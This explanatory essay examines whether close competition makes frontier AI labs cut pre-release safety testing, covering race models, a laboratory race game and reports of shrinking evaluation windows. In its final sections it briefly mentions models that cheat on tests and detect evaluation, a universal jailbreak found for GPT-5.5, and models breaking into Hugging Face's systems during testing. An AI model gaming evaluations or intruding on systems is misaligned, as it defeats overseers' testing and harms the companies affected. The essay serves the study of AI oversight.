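# Does close competition make AI labs less cautious about releases? Rival explanations and how to test them

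## The claim, the measures and the ways they can mislead

A handful of companies, often called frontier labs or just labs, build the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new model, a lab usually tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and often lets outside specialists test it too. This takes weeks, during which a rival can release something first. Researchers have worried for more than a decade that competition would gradually weaken this testing.

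Release caution is the effort and delay a lab accepts to find and reduce a model's risks before releasing it. Competitive closeness is how small the capability gap is between a lab and its nearest rival. The claim is that greater competitive closeness makes labs less cautious. Another month of testing makes little difference to either lab when one is two years ahead, but it may decide which one leads when they are nearly level.

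*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how competition can make companies less cautious. A company that speeds up by spending less on safety, security and impact evaluation improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses the claim as a formula. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety level (from 0 to 1) equals its lead divided by the "enmity" between teams, up to the maximum of 1. Below that maximum, halving the lead halves the safety level. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), raises a similar concern about late-stage work on artificial general intelligence "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety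 precautions".

The claim is that close competition causes labs to be less cautious about releases. If tests got shorter as labs caught up with each other, that would fit the claim, but it would also fit several other explanations.

### Measuring closeness

Researchers mostly use public test scores to measure how close AI labs are to one another. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, combines nine evaluations into one index. On October 27, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on it, one point above its nearest rival, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50.

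*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tracks the longer trend using ratings from LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between the answers of two models. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. Because one lab can hold several ranks, the paper also counts developers, and the number within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. These figures show a crowded field, but they don't quite measure the gap between a leader and its nearest rival, which is what the claim is about.

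The measured gap between models depends partly on how the index is built. When Artificial Analysis switched to a new version of its index, which gives most of its weight to private test material, the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model (one whose files anyone can download) went from 3 points to 12. The gap also depends on the subject tested, since Claude Opus 5.5 led only three of the nine evaluations. Public scores leave out models that labs have built but not released, so two labs with similar public scores may have internal models of very different capability. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the capabilities of unreleased models may be especially hard to assess.

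### Measuring caution

Nobody can observe release caution directly, so researchers use observable stand-ins, or caution proxies. Five are common, and each can fall while caution stays the same.

The testing window is the time evaluators have with a model before its release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) compares this with the one week that outside evaluators had with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and concludes that one to three weeks often reveal only obvious vulnerabilities. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers describe getting days where they once had weeks. But a window can shrink harmlessly if the lab moves outside testing into the training period, as some evaluators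 recommend. The number of days is also a crude measure of testing, because Axios found that testers often share one rate-limited connection and quickly hit its cap, so even a long window may contain little testing.

Release lag is the time between a model being ready for use inside a lab and its public release. A lab may hold a model back so that only it can profit from the model, and if that motive weakens, the lag shrinks even though the lab is no less cautious. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. Participants thought secrecy could speed up a lab's own research. The release date can also be ambiguous. The Chinese lab Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model and opened hosted access on July 16, 2026,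 but released the weights eleven days later, with advice to run them on at least 64 accelerator chips. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates per model: announcement, hosted access, downloadable weights, and when a given group of users can actually run it.

A system card is the public document in which a lab reports a model's safety tests and safeguards. An observer can count its pages and check whether it appeared on release day. But a card may get shorter because the lab has moved detail elsewhere, for instance into the Model Report, the risk report that signatories of the EU Code give to the EU AI Office. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, includes a more informative measure, which is how long the safety teams had to consider the results before deployment.

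Labs may also have a strategic reason to publish less. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a lab that privately knows whether its model has a hazard and how advanced its research is. A rival that sees a published warning can infer progress and speed up, so a lab might test thoroughly and then not publish the results. OpenAI did respond to a progress signal of this kind when it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough. We cannot tell from the public record whether a safety disclosure by Anthropic ever changed OpenAI's release schedule.

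The fourth proxy is outside evaluation. Evaluators have typically tested a saved version of a model through a remote connection. In March 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR piloted what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first embedded assessment, which gives evaluators access to a lab's live internal systems. If one embedded assessment replaces three remote tests, the number of outside tests falls even though scrutiny may well increase.

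Withheld releases are models that a lab finished and chose not to make public. Their number can fall because labs now have a middle option, which is to give a dangerous model to defenders first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) simulates this for cybersecurity with five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. Keeping attackers one generation behind cut the simulated attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.26. A lab that does this instead of shelving the model is no longer counted as withholding a release, even though it has not become reckless.

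### Two labs and four ways to go wrong

Suppose lab A leads lab B by 30 points on some index, and both give outside testers 20 days. Over 27 monthly readings, the gap narrows to 4 points and the testing time falls to 7 days. If the race explanation is right, the testing time fell because the gap narrowed.

A confounder is a third factor that affects both closeness and caution and so creates or distorts a link between them. Suppose investors put a lot of money into the field, and lab B buys chips and catches up with lab A. The same investors want revenue and press both labs to ship, so both test less, even if neither is reacting to the other. *Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research* (2021) explains that the simplest confounder in a causal diagram has one arrow to the cause and another to the outcome, and that including it in a suitable regression can remove the bias.

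A mediator is a variable on the causal path between cause and effect. If the tighter race leads both labs to release every two months instead of every six, and this leaves testers fewer days per model, then release frequency is part of how competition reduces testing time. The part of the effect that runs through the mediator is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect.

Under reverse causality, less caution makes the competition closer. Suppose B cuts its testing to 7 days, releases each model 13 days sooner, and gains on A in the public rankings. The 2019 account of the race to the bottom allows for this, because there cutting safety benefits a company by raising its rank. Checking whether caution or closeness changed first helps somewhat but doesn't settle the matter, since A may expect B to catch up and shorten its tests in advance.

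Measurement error is the difference between what the record shows and what was true. If A has an unreleased model 25 points better than its public one, the real gap hardly closed. Purely random error in the measured gap tends to make a real effect look smaller. Error that varies with how close the competition is is more misleading. If close competition makes labs publish less about tests that they still run, the record will show caution falling as competition gets closer, as the claim predicts.

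### Why two falling lines always correlate

The figures for the two labs would correlate even if competition had no effect. Write each series as a straight line plus independent noise, where $t$ counts months:

$$\text{gap}_t = a - bt + u_t, \qquad \text{window}_t = c - dt + v_t$$

No term connects the gap to the window. Over $n$ readings the months have variance $V = (n^2-1)/12$, and the correlation comes out at about

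$$r \approx \frac{bdV}{\sqrt{(b^2V+\sigma_u^2)(d^2V+\sigma_v^2)}}$$

where $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ are the standard deviations of the noise. Let the gap narrow by one point a month and the window by half a day, with noise of 5 points and 2.5 days. With 27 readings $V$ is about 61 and $r$ about 0.71. The textbook test calls anything beyond 0.38 significant. More months make it worse, because $V$ grows and pushes $r$ towards 1.

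Statisticians have known about this for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of English marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate. Both fell between 1866 and 1911, and their correlation was 0.9512. By the ordinary test, the odds against getting such a correlation by chance were many millions to one, but Yule still thought it was a fluke. He reasoned that forty-six years may be a short piece of a long, slow curve. Short pieces of such curves are nearly straight, and two nearly straight lines correlate at almost exactly plus or minus one. He disliked the usual explanation that time is the common cause, because there need not be a third factor at all.

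Unrelated series can also appear correlated without steady trends. In a random walk, each value is the last value plus a random step. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, cite a variance of about 0.241 for the ordinary correlation between two long, unrelated walks. The standard deviation is therefore 0.49, so a correlation of 0.5 in either direction is unremarkable. Using ranks instead of raw values reduces this spread but doesn't eliminate it. The standard rank tests assume that successive readings are independent, and the probability that they falsely indicate a link between unrelated walks approaches one as the series get longer.

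So a chart that shows the labs converging while testing windows shrink is very weak evidence about cause. Month-to-month changes and comparisons between labs within the same month are more informative than levels, but they leave few usable observations.

### Rival explanations, and when to adjust for them

Other explanations also fit much of the record. One is release cadence. Labs now ship more incremental releases, which change an existing model modestly and may need less testing than a new generation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) examined eight labs and found that the median time between a lab's successive advances on a benchmark was roughly 2.6 to 4.8 months, depending on the subject, with OpenAI and Anthropic the fastest. Another explanation is process maturity, since teams with practice and automated tools can do the same checks in fewer days. A third is regulation, which changes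 what labs must test and where they report it, so public signs of caution can shift for legal reasons.

The last is reverse causality, in which labs catch up because they cut corners. But labs can also catch up in other ways. Raman and colleagues found that a developer 10 points further behind in a category gained, on average, 4.8 points more there with its later releases. Their model includes no safety cuts and explains catch-up by diminishing returns to investment. They caution, though, that competition and development evolve jointly, which makes causes hard to separate.

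Rising danger has the opposite effect, because a lab with unchanged attitudes would test models for longer as they got better at hacking or biology. If danger alone would have raised testing time at labs A and B from 20 days to 30, and they now test for 7, then something else cut testing by 23 days, though the record shows a drop of only 13. If they still tested for 20 days, the record would show no drop despite a cut of 10. Flat testing times during a tightening race are therefore weak evidence that competition has no effect.

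Putting all these factors into a regression to isolate the effect of competition can go badly wrong, because some of the "confounders" may be mediators. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for education researchers, says that estimating the total effect of a cause requires adjusting for confounders but not for mediators.

Suppose close competition really did cause the entire 13-day drop in the two labs' testing time, 8 days because releases became more frequent and 5 because each release got less attention. A researcher who holds release frequency constant will find an effect of 5 days and conclude that release frequency explains most of the drop, even though in this example competition caused the more frequent releases.

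The error can also enlarge an effect or reverse its sign. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated the effect of education on breast cancer. In total, education raised risk by 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking, which education reduces, raised the estimate to 13 points because it removed a path that had been offsetting the others. At the labs, a close race might take 8 days from testers through faster releases and give back 3 through extra scrutiny. The total effect would be a loss of 5 days, but a regression that adjusts for release frequency would show a gain of 3, as if competition made labs more careful.

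Release frequency may well be both a cause and an effect of close competition. Cheaper training would speed up releases with or without a rival nearby, and a near rival would speed them up further. OpenAI and Anthropic release most often and are also one point apart at the top of the October index, which we would expect whether closeness speeds up releases or frequent releases bring labs closer together. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) argues that researchers must decide which effect they want to estimate, and in which causal structure, before they choose controls. Researchers testing whether competition shortens testing by any route should not control for the part of release frequency that competition causes. If they want to know whether competition makes labs take less care over a release of a given size, at a given pace, they need to hold frequency constant and assume that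 no unmeasured factor affects both the pace of releases and the care taken over them.

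## What race models and laboratory race games predict

In a model or a laboratory game, the researcher decides what affects what, so investors, regulators and better testing tools can't confound the result. But the result depends on the researcher's rules, and small changes to those rules can reverse it.

In most race models, a lab divides its effort between speed and safety, and shifts effort to speed until the gain in its chance of winning no longer makes up for the added risk. That gain is largest when two labs are level.

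### Why a leader with a close rival cuts safety

Armstrong and colleagues model $n$ teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to everyone else, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

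Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can still win by cutting its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$, for an expected payoff of about $s-\Delta$. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The runner-up has no reason to undercut as long as

$$s-\Delta \le s(1-e), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad s \le \Delta/e.$$

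The leader chooses the highest safety level, up to 1, that meets this condition, and still wins. This gives the formula quoted earlier. The leader is therefore the one who becomes less careful here, and a near rival is enough to cause this.

The result changes if each team knows only its own capability $x$. Each team then chooses $s = x/(en-e+1)$, again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk, regardless of how close their rivals are. If teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, they all choose $\mu/(en)$. For two teams with $e=1$ and $\mu=2$, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster when capabilities are public, 33% when each team knows only its own, and zero when no team knows any.

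In this model, closeness therefore matters only if the teams can see it. Leaderboards partly show real labs how close they are. The model also fixes each team's capability before anyone chooses a safety level, which rules out reverse causality by assumption.

### Being close and being behind

A race model can make a lab's caution depend on how close its rival is or on whether the lab is ahead or behind. These are separate variables, because two labs 24 months apart are equally far from each other, but only one is behind.

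A formula for the chance of winning helps to show when each one matters. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a contest in which each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by the same factor. For two labs, one of them $\ell$ months ahead, the leader's chance is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa \ell}}$$

In Gan's model, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning by $e^{\kappa}$. Gan sets $\kappa$ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If a lab's chance of winning is $p$, one more month of lead raises it by roughly $\kappa p(1-p)$. This gain is largest at $p = 1/2$, when the labs are level.

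How much risk is that month worth? Let winning be worth $\Pi$, and let a catastrophe cost the lab a further $D$ whether or not it would have won. The month adds $\Pi\kappa p(1-p)$ to the expected prize. An extra risk $h$ of catastrophe costs $h(D+\Pi p)$. The lab breaks even at

$$h = \frac{\kappa\,\Pi\,p(1-p)}{D+\Pi p}.$$

Gan's own labs are always level in equilibrium, but the same function gives these values for two labs with a gap:

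| Lab's position | Chance of winning | Gain from one more month | Risk worth taking if only the prize is at stake ($D=0$) | Risk worth taking if catastrophe also costs ten times the prize ($D=10\Pi$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months behind | 14% | 0.9 points | 6.4% | 0.09% |
| Level | 50% | 1.9 points | 3.8% | 0.18% |
| 24 months ahead | 86% | 0.9 points | 1.1% | 0.08% |

If a lab has only the prize to lose, the one behind takes the most risk, because it probably wasn't going to win anyway. If a catastrophe would badly hurt a lab whatever its rank, labs that are level take the most risk. The second case is probably closer to reality, because a lab that caused a disaster would lose customers and face lawsuits even in third place. But nobody has measured the size of that loss, $D$, so we can't tell from theory whether to look for falling caution among labs that are level or among those that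 have dropped back.

### Releasing early or letting the rival go first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model the release decision directly. Two identical firms can each release an AI product now, or spend a period testing it and release later. A firm that releases an unsafe product incurs a loss. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market after the other firm releases its own.

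In a simple example, two firms each have a product with a 20% chance of being unsafe, and either both products are safe or both are unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period if it has the whole market, an unsafe one costs 5, and testing catches every fault. Each firm's expected payoff is 0.4 if both wait and 0.3 if both release immediately.

Whether the two firms release early or wait depends on how much of the later market an early firm keeps. At 80%, releasing early is more profitable whatever the rival does, so both do it and end up worse off than if both had waited. At 70%, each firm does best by matching the other, so both may wait or both may rush. Choi and colleagues call the rush a race driven by "fear of missing out". At 60%, both wait.

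If testing catches only 75% of the faults and the early firm's share stays at 60%, one firm releases early and the other holds back, because the firm that waits can learn from its rival's release whether the shared design is safe. The firm that waits does slightly better (0.32 against 0.28). More generally, Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe product rises, firms go from rushing, to releasing less than would maximise their joint profit, to not releasing early at all.

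The firms are identical in all of these cases, so the closeness of the competition never changes. The outcome depends on the reward for being first and on what each firm can learn from the other. If a lab releases a model much like one that its rival released a month earlier, the public has already done some of the testing, so a short testing window for the second model may not mean the lab was careless.

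Firms are less patient in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where players race and deploy early "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". They treat coming second as an unbounded loss, whereas in the Choi model the second firm still gets part of the market. This difference in assumptions explains much of the disagreement. The Choi model's assumption seems more plausible for commercial labs, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released models that weren't the best available and still found customers.

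### Does another rival make things worse?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) predicts that competition makes AI labs less cautious. In its model, firms split scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When there are more firms, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

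More money per firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk depends on the same cutoff. When the number of firms is below the cutoff, extra money can make the race safer, because each firm can afford more safety as well as more speed. Above the cutoff, extra money raises the risk.

Polborn, one of the three authors, had reached the opposite result about the number of competitors a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). Players in that model choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make it more useful in the competition, but the most reckless player's choice sets the danger for everyone. In the model, a single developer is fairly safe, two competitors are the worst case, and adding more reduces the recklessness.

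In a crowded field, a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins, so players gain less from loosening restrictions. The gain is proportional to $(N-1)/N^2$, which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. But each player is also less likely to win as the number of players grows, so each has less to lose and more reason to loosen restrictions. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that two players are worse than three only if the most reckless one values winning less than it fears a catastrophe.

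The two models differ in what a lab gives up for safety. In the 2025 model, the only downside of restrictions is that they weaken the technology. In the 2026 model, safety uses up resources that could have gone into speed. Real labs face both tradeoffs. The top of the field has become more crowded since 2024, and these models make different predictions about whether that should make labs less careful.

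### How much slower would labs go under a common rule?

Gan tries to quantify the harm from racing. In Gan's model, three labs each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

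| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan takes the 75% racing risk as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then fits the strength of the contest so that three racing labs choose to use half their computing power for research. The model contributes the comparison with the common rule, but the size of the gap depends on that input. If the racing risk is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a gap of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

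The labs go faster than the common rule would allow because each counts only a third of the danger it creates and each wants the prize. At 75% risk, removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk, but removing it after the other cause closes only 39%. The average of the two orders is 65%, and it drops to 44% at 25% risk. So even in one model with every variable known, it is hard to say how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize.

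One lab acting cautiously alone does little to reduce the risk. If one lab slows to the common-rule pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to all three labs. The University of Chicago article reports a more hopeful result from the Bueno de Mesquita model, in which rivals should slow down if one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large relative to what each lab stands to keep anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. At the baseline values, the effect is zero.

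Gan also describes a case in which labs are as close as possible and don't race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all would work from a shared frontier and none could get ahead. They would then slow to the pace set by the common rule. Closeness makes labs hurry only if going faster can still win them a lead.

The model has two large limitations for studying release caution. Safety's share of computing power is fixed at 5%, so labs can go faster but can't choose to test less thoroughly. The labs are also symmetric, with no visible leads, so the results don't show what happens when a lead narrows.

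### What people did in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their game builds on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1, while unsafe developers skip the cost and move faster. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. The average age was 28.5, and 44% were South African.

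Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's past moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The round payoffs, in experimental currency, were:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

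The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The average game ran for 9.56 rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

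The results didn't support the preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about equally often when the maximum risk was 60% (55.8% of decisions) and when it was 90% (56.4%). Their risk tolerance, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices either.

The experimenters added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their model predicted. Players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small-to-moderate difference from the other groups (0.32 to 0.34 standard deviations). The groups are hard to compare because the experimenters ran them at different times and 69% of the 10% group was South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups are no longer significant once the regressions include nationality and the other controls.

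In exploratory analyses, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. In the fullest regression, if a player's own last move had been Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8, enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The exploratory analyses also showed that players who chose Unsafe in the first round tended to do so later.

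Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, which gives the paper its title, but the statistical support is thin. In the fullest regression, after a round in which both had played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have about a 57% chance when one step behind. Leaving the first-round choice out of the regression raises p to 0.113. The preregistered type of regression gives a similar coefficient, with p = 0.064.

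The effect also depends on the player's last move. After a player chooses Unsafe while the rival chooses Safe, the estimated effect of being ahead becomes slightly positive, at about 0.17. A simpler regression that averages over these histories also gives a small positive coefficient for being ahead. This may be because playing Unsafe puts players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were already inclined to play Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han say that their estimates are associations and don't isolate the effect of one round on the next.

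They also built a small evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread. With a maximum risk of 10%, players who are always Unsafe do best. At 60%, players who open with Unsafe and then copy their rival do best, and at 90%, those who open with Safe and then copy do best. Copying can lock a pair into unsafe play after one early move, even if neither player is especially fond of risk.

None of this tests the effect of close competition. The regressions use the gap as a signed number, so a player two steps ahead and a player two steps behind fall on opposite sides of zero, although their races are equally close. If close races made players less cautious, Unsafe choices would peak at a gap of zero, which a straight line can't show. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning head starts of different sizes. Random assignment would also solve the problem that players' positions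 currently result from their own choices.

The rules themselves encourage players who are behind to take risks. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could play Unsafe without fearing one and earn more each round. This is the $D=0$ case from earlier, in which theory predicts that the lab behind takes the most risk. If losers could suffer setbacks too, the pattern might well weaken or disappear.

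Every participant had a rival, so the experiment has no baseline for how people would choose without one. It gives some evidence that people respond to a rival's risky move with one of their own, in a setting where investors, laand changing test methods can't affect the choice. But it provides no way to convert that response into days of testing at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, where a decision involves hundreds of staff and far more money than the experiment's £2. Fernández Domingos and Han don't appear to have published a companion experiment, but they list longer races, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns as things to try next.

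## What staff, outside testers and company policies say

Race models assume that labs react to their rivals. People who work at the labs or test their models can sometimes tell us whether this happens, and a few companies' written policies include a response to rivals.

### From months to days at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, said they got "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The main comparison was with GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for up to six months before releasing it in March 2023. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, a person familiar with that work said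 the tests found dangerous capabilities only after two months. A one-week test would miss anything that takes two months to find, but GPT-4's testers probably spent part of that time working out what to look for, which later testers could reuse.

The sources also complained about which models OpenAI tested. The company had promised to check whether someone could adapt its models for misuse, such as making biological weapons. This check requires fine-tuning (further training on specialised data). According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. It also ran tests on checkpoints (versions saved during development), which a former technical employee called bad practice.

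OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that no common standard required fine-tuning, and that automated tests had saved time. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early versions since GPT-4, so the use of checkpoints isn't a change from the six-month baseline.

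The sources said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. This is the most direct evidence that competition was the motive. But one person who tested o3, the model OpenAI was about to release, gave a somewhat different reason: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." A company without rivals would also lose revenue by making eager customers wait. A close rival adds pressure because those customers can leave, but we can't tell from the quote how much of the hurry came from that.

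The eight sources selected themselves, and people who thought the tests were adequate had little reason to talk to a journalist. Testers know how many days they got, but most of them probably weren't present when executives chose the release date, so their accounts are better evidence of how much time they had than of why. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) carried the same story, but both relied on the Financial Times and add no independent witnesses. The baseline is also a single model, GPT-4, which was a new generation, whereas many later releases were updates.

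### What testers blamed in 2026

The testers who told Axios in July 2026 that they now got days instead of weeks to test models mostly didn't blame rivalry, though Axios itself described US companies as racing to get models to market. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that labs give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". He thought that short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests all followed from this. Even a lab with no competitors could give outsiders only three days if nobody could make it give them more. Chan's explanation accounts well for why windows are short, but less well for why they got shorter, because access was already voluntary in 2023.

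Testing costs have changed more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. Chan added that models increasingly cheat on tests and notice when someone is evaluating them. Both problems make each day of testing less useful, even if the lab is as careful as before.

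Testers' dependence on labs' goodwill also affects what they are willing to say in public. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before it was published. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. Named testers therefore have a reason to understate problems, while those who speak anonymously may be unhappier than most testers. We don't know which bias is larger.

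### Dated testing windows

Access dates are harder to slant than opinions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside groups rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect the published figures and spot-checked the results. METR confirms that it got access to GPT-4.5 one week before release and to GPT-5 four weeks before. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from the software company MindStudio and is weaker evidence than the rest.

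| Lab and outside evaluator | Model | Release | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, METR | o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
| | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| | o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days or "three weeks" |
| | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks |
| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, SecureBio | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 3 days |
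| Anthropic, METR | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 week |
| Anthropic, UK AI Security Institute | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Access 7 days before launch |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days |

These testing windows haven't shrunk steadily. METR already had only six days with o1-preview, seven months before the Financial Times report. Its time with OpenAI's models rose to three weeks by August 2025, even though the leaderboard gaps that Raman and colleagues measured were narrowing over the longer period. This counts against the simple claim that every step towards a closer race shortens the tests. It isn't strong evidence against competition having any effect, because more dangerous models should get longer tests anyway, and METR may have become better at negotiating access.

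The drop to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can be explained without a loss of caution, since METR considered the model a low-risk incremental improvement. The UK institute's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 are harder to explain that way. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers, declined to give a formal assessment of the same model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

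Even METR's longer testing periods were short. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR said on the record that it had evaluated o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time" and that more effort would probably reveal better performance. Other testers of o3 reportedly had less than a week. Both accounts can be right, because a lab can give different testers different amounts of time.

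A release can also be rushed even when outside testers have had access for weeks. Outside testers had versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch on May 13. But according to Windows Central, an earlier report said the safety team had little time for its final tests, and quoted a source saying that OpenAI "planned the launch after-party before knowing if it was safe to launch".

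The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets around the model's safeguards across many requests, after six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration. Counting the days testers had would not show whether they could properly test the final version.

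Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to making testers wait for finished models, because tests just before release come too late for some risks. Its example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during pre-release testing. Testers had complained in 2025 about getting unfinished models, so ideally they would have access both during development and to the final version.

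A release like GPT-6 Astra's is hard to score for caution. Apollo's three days look very short for a model that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes as the company's first to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. But OpenAI also introduced alignment evaluations that could block internal use of its models, and restricted Astra's initial internal deployment. It may have become more careful about internal use while giving Apollo very little time.

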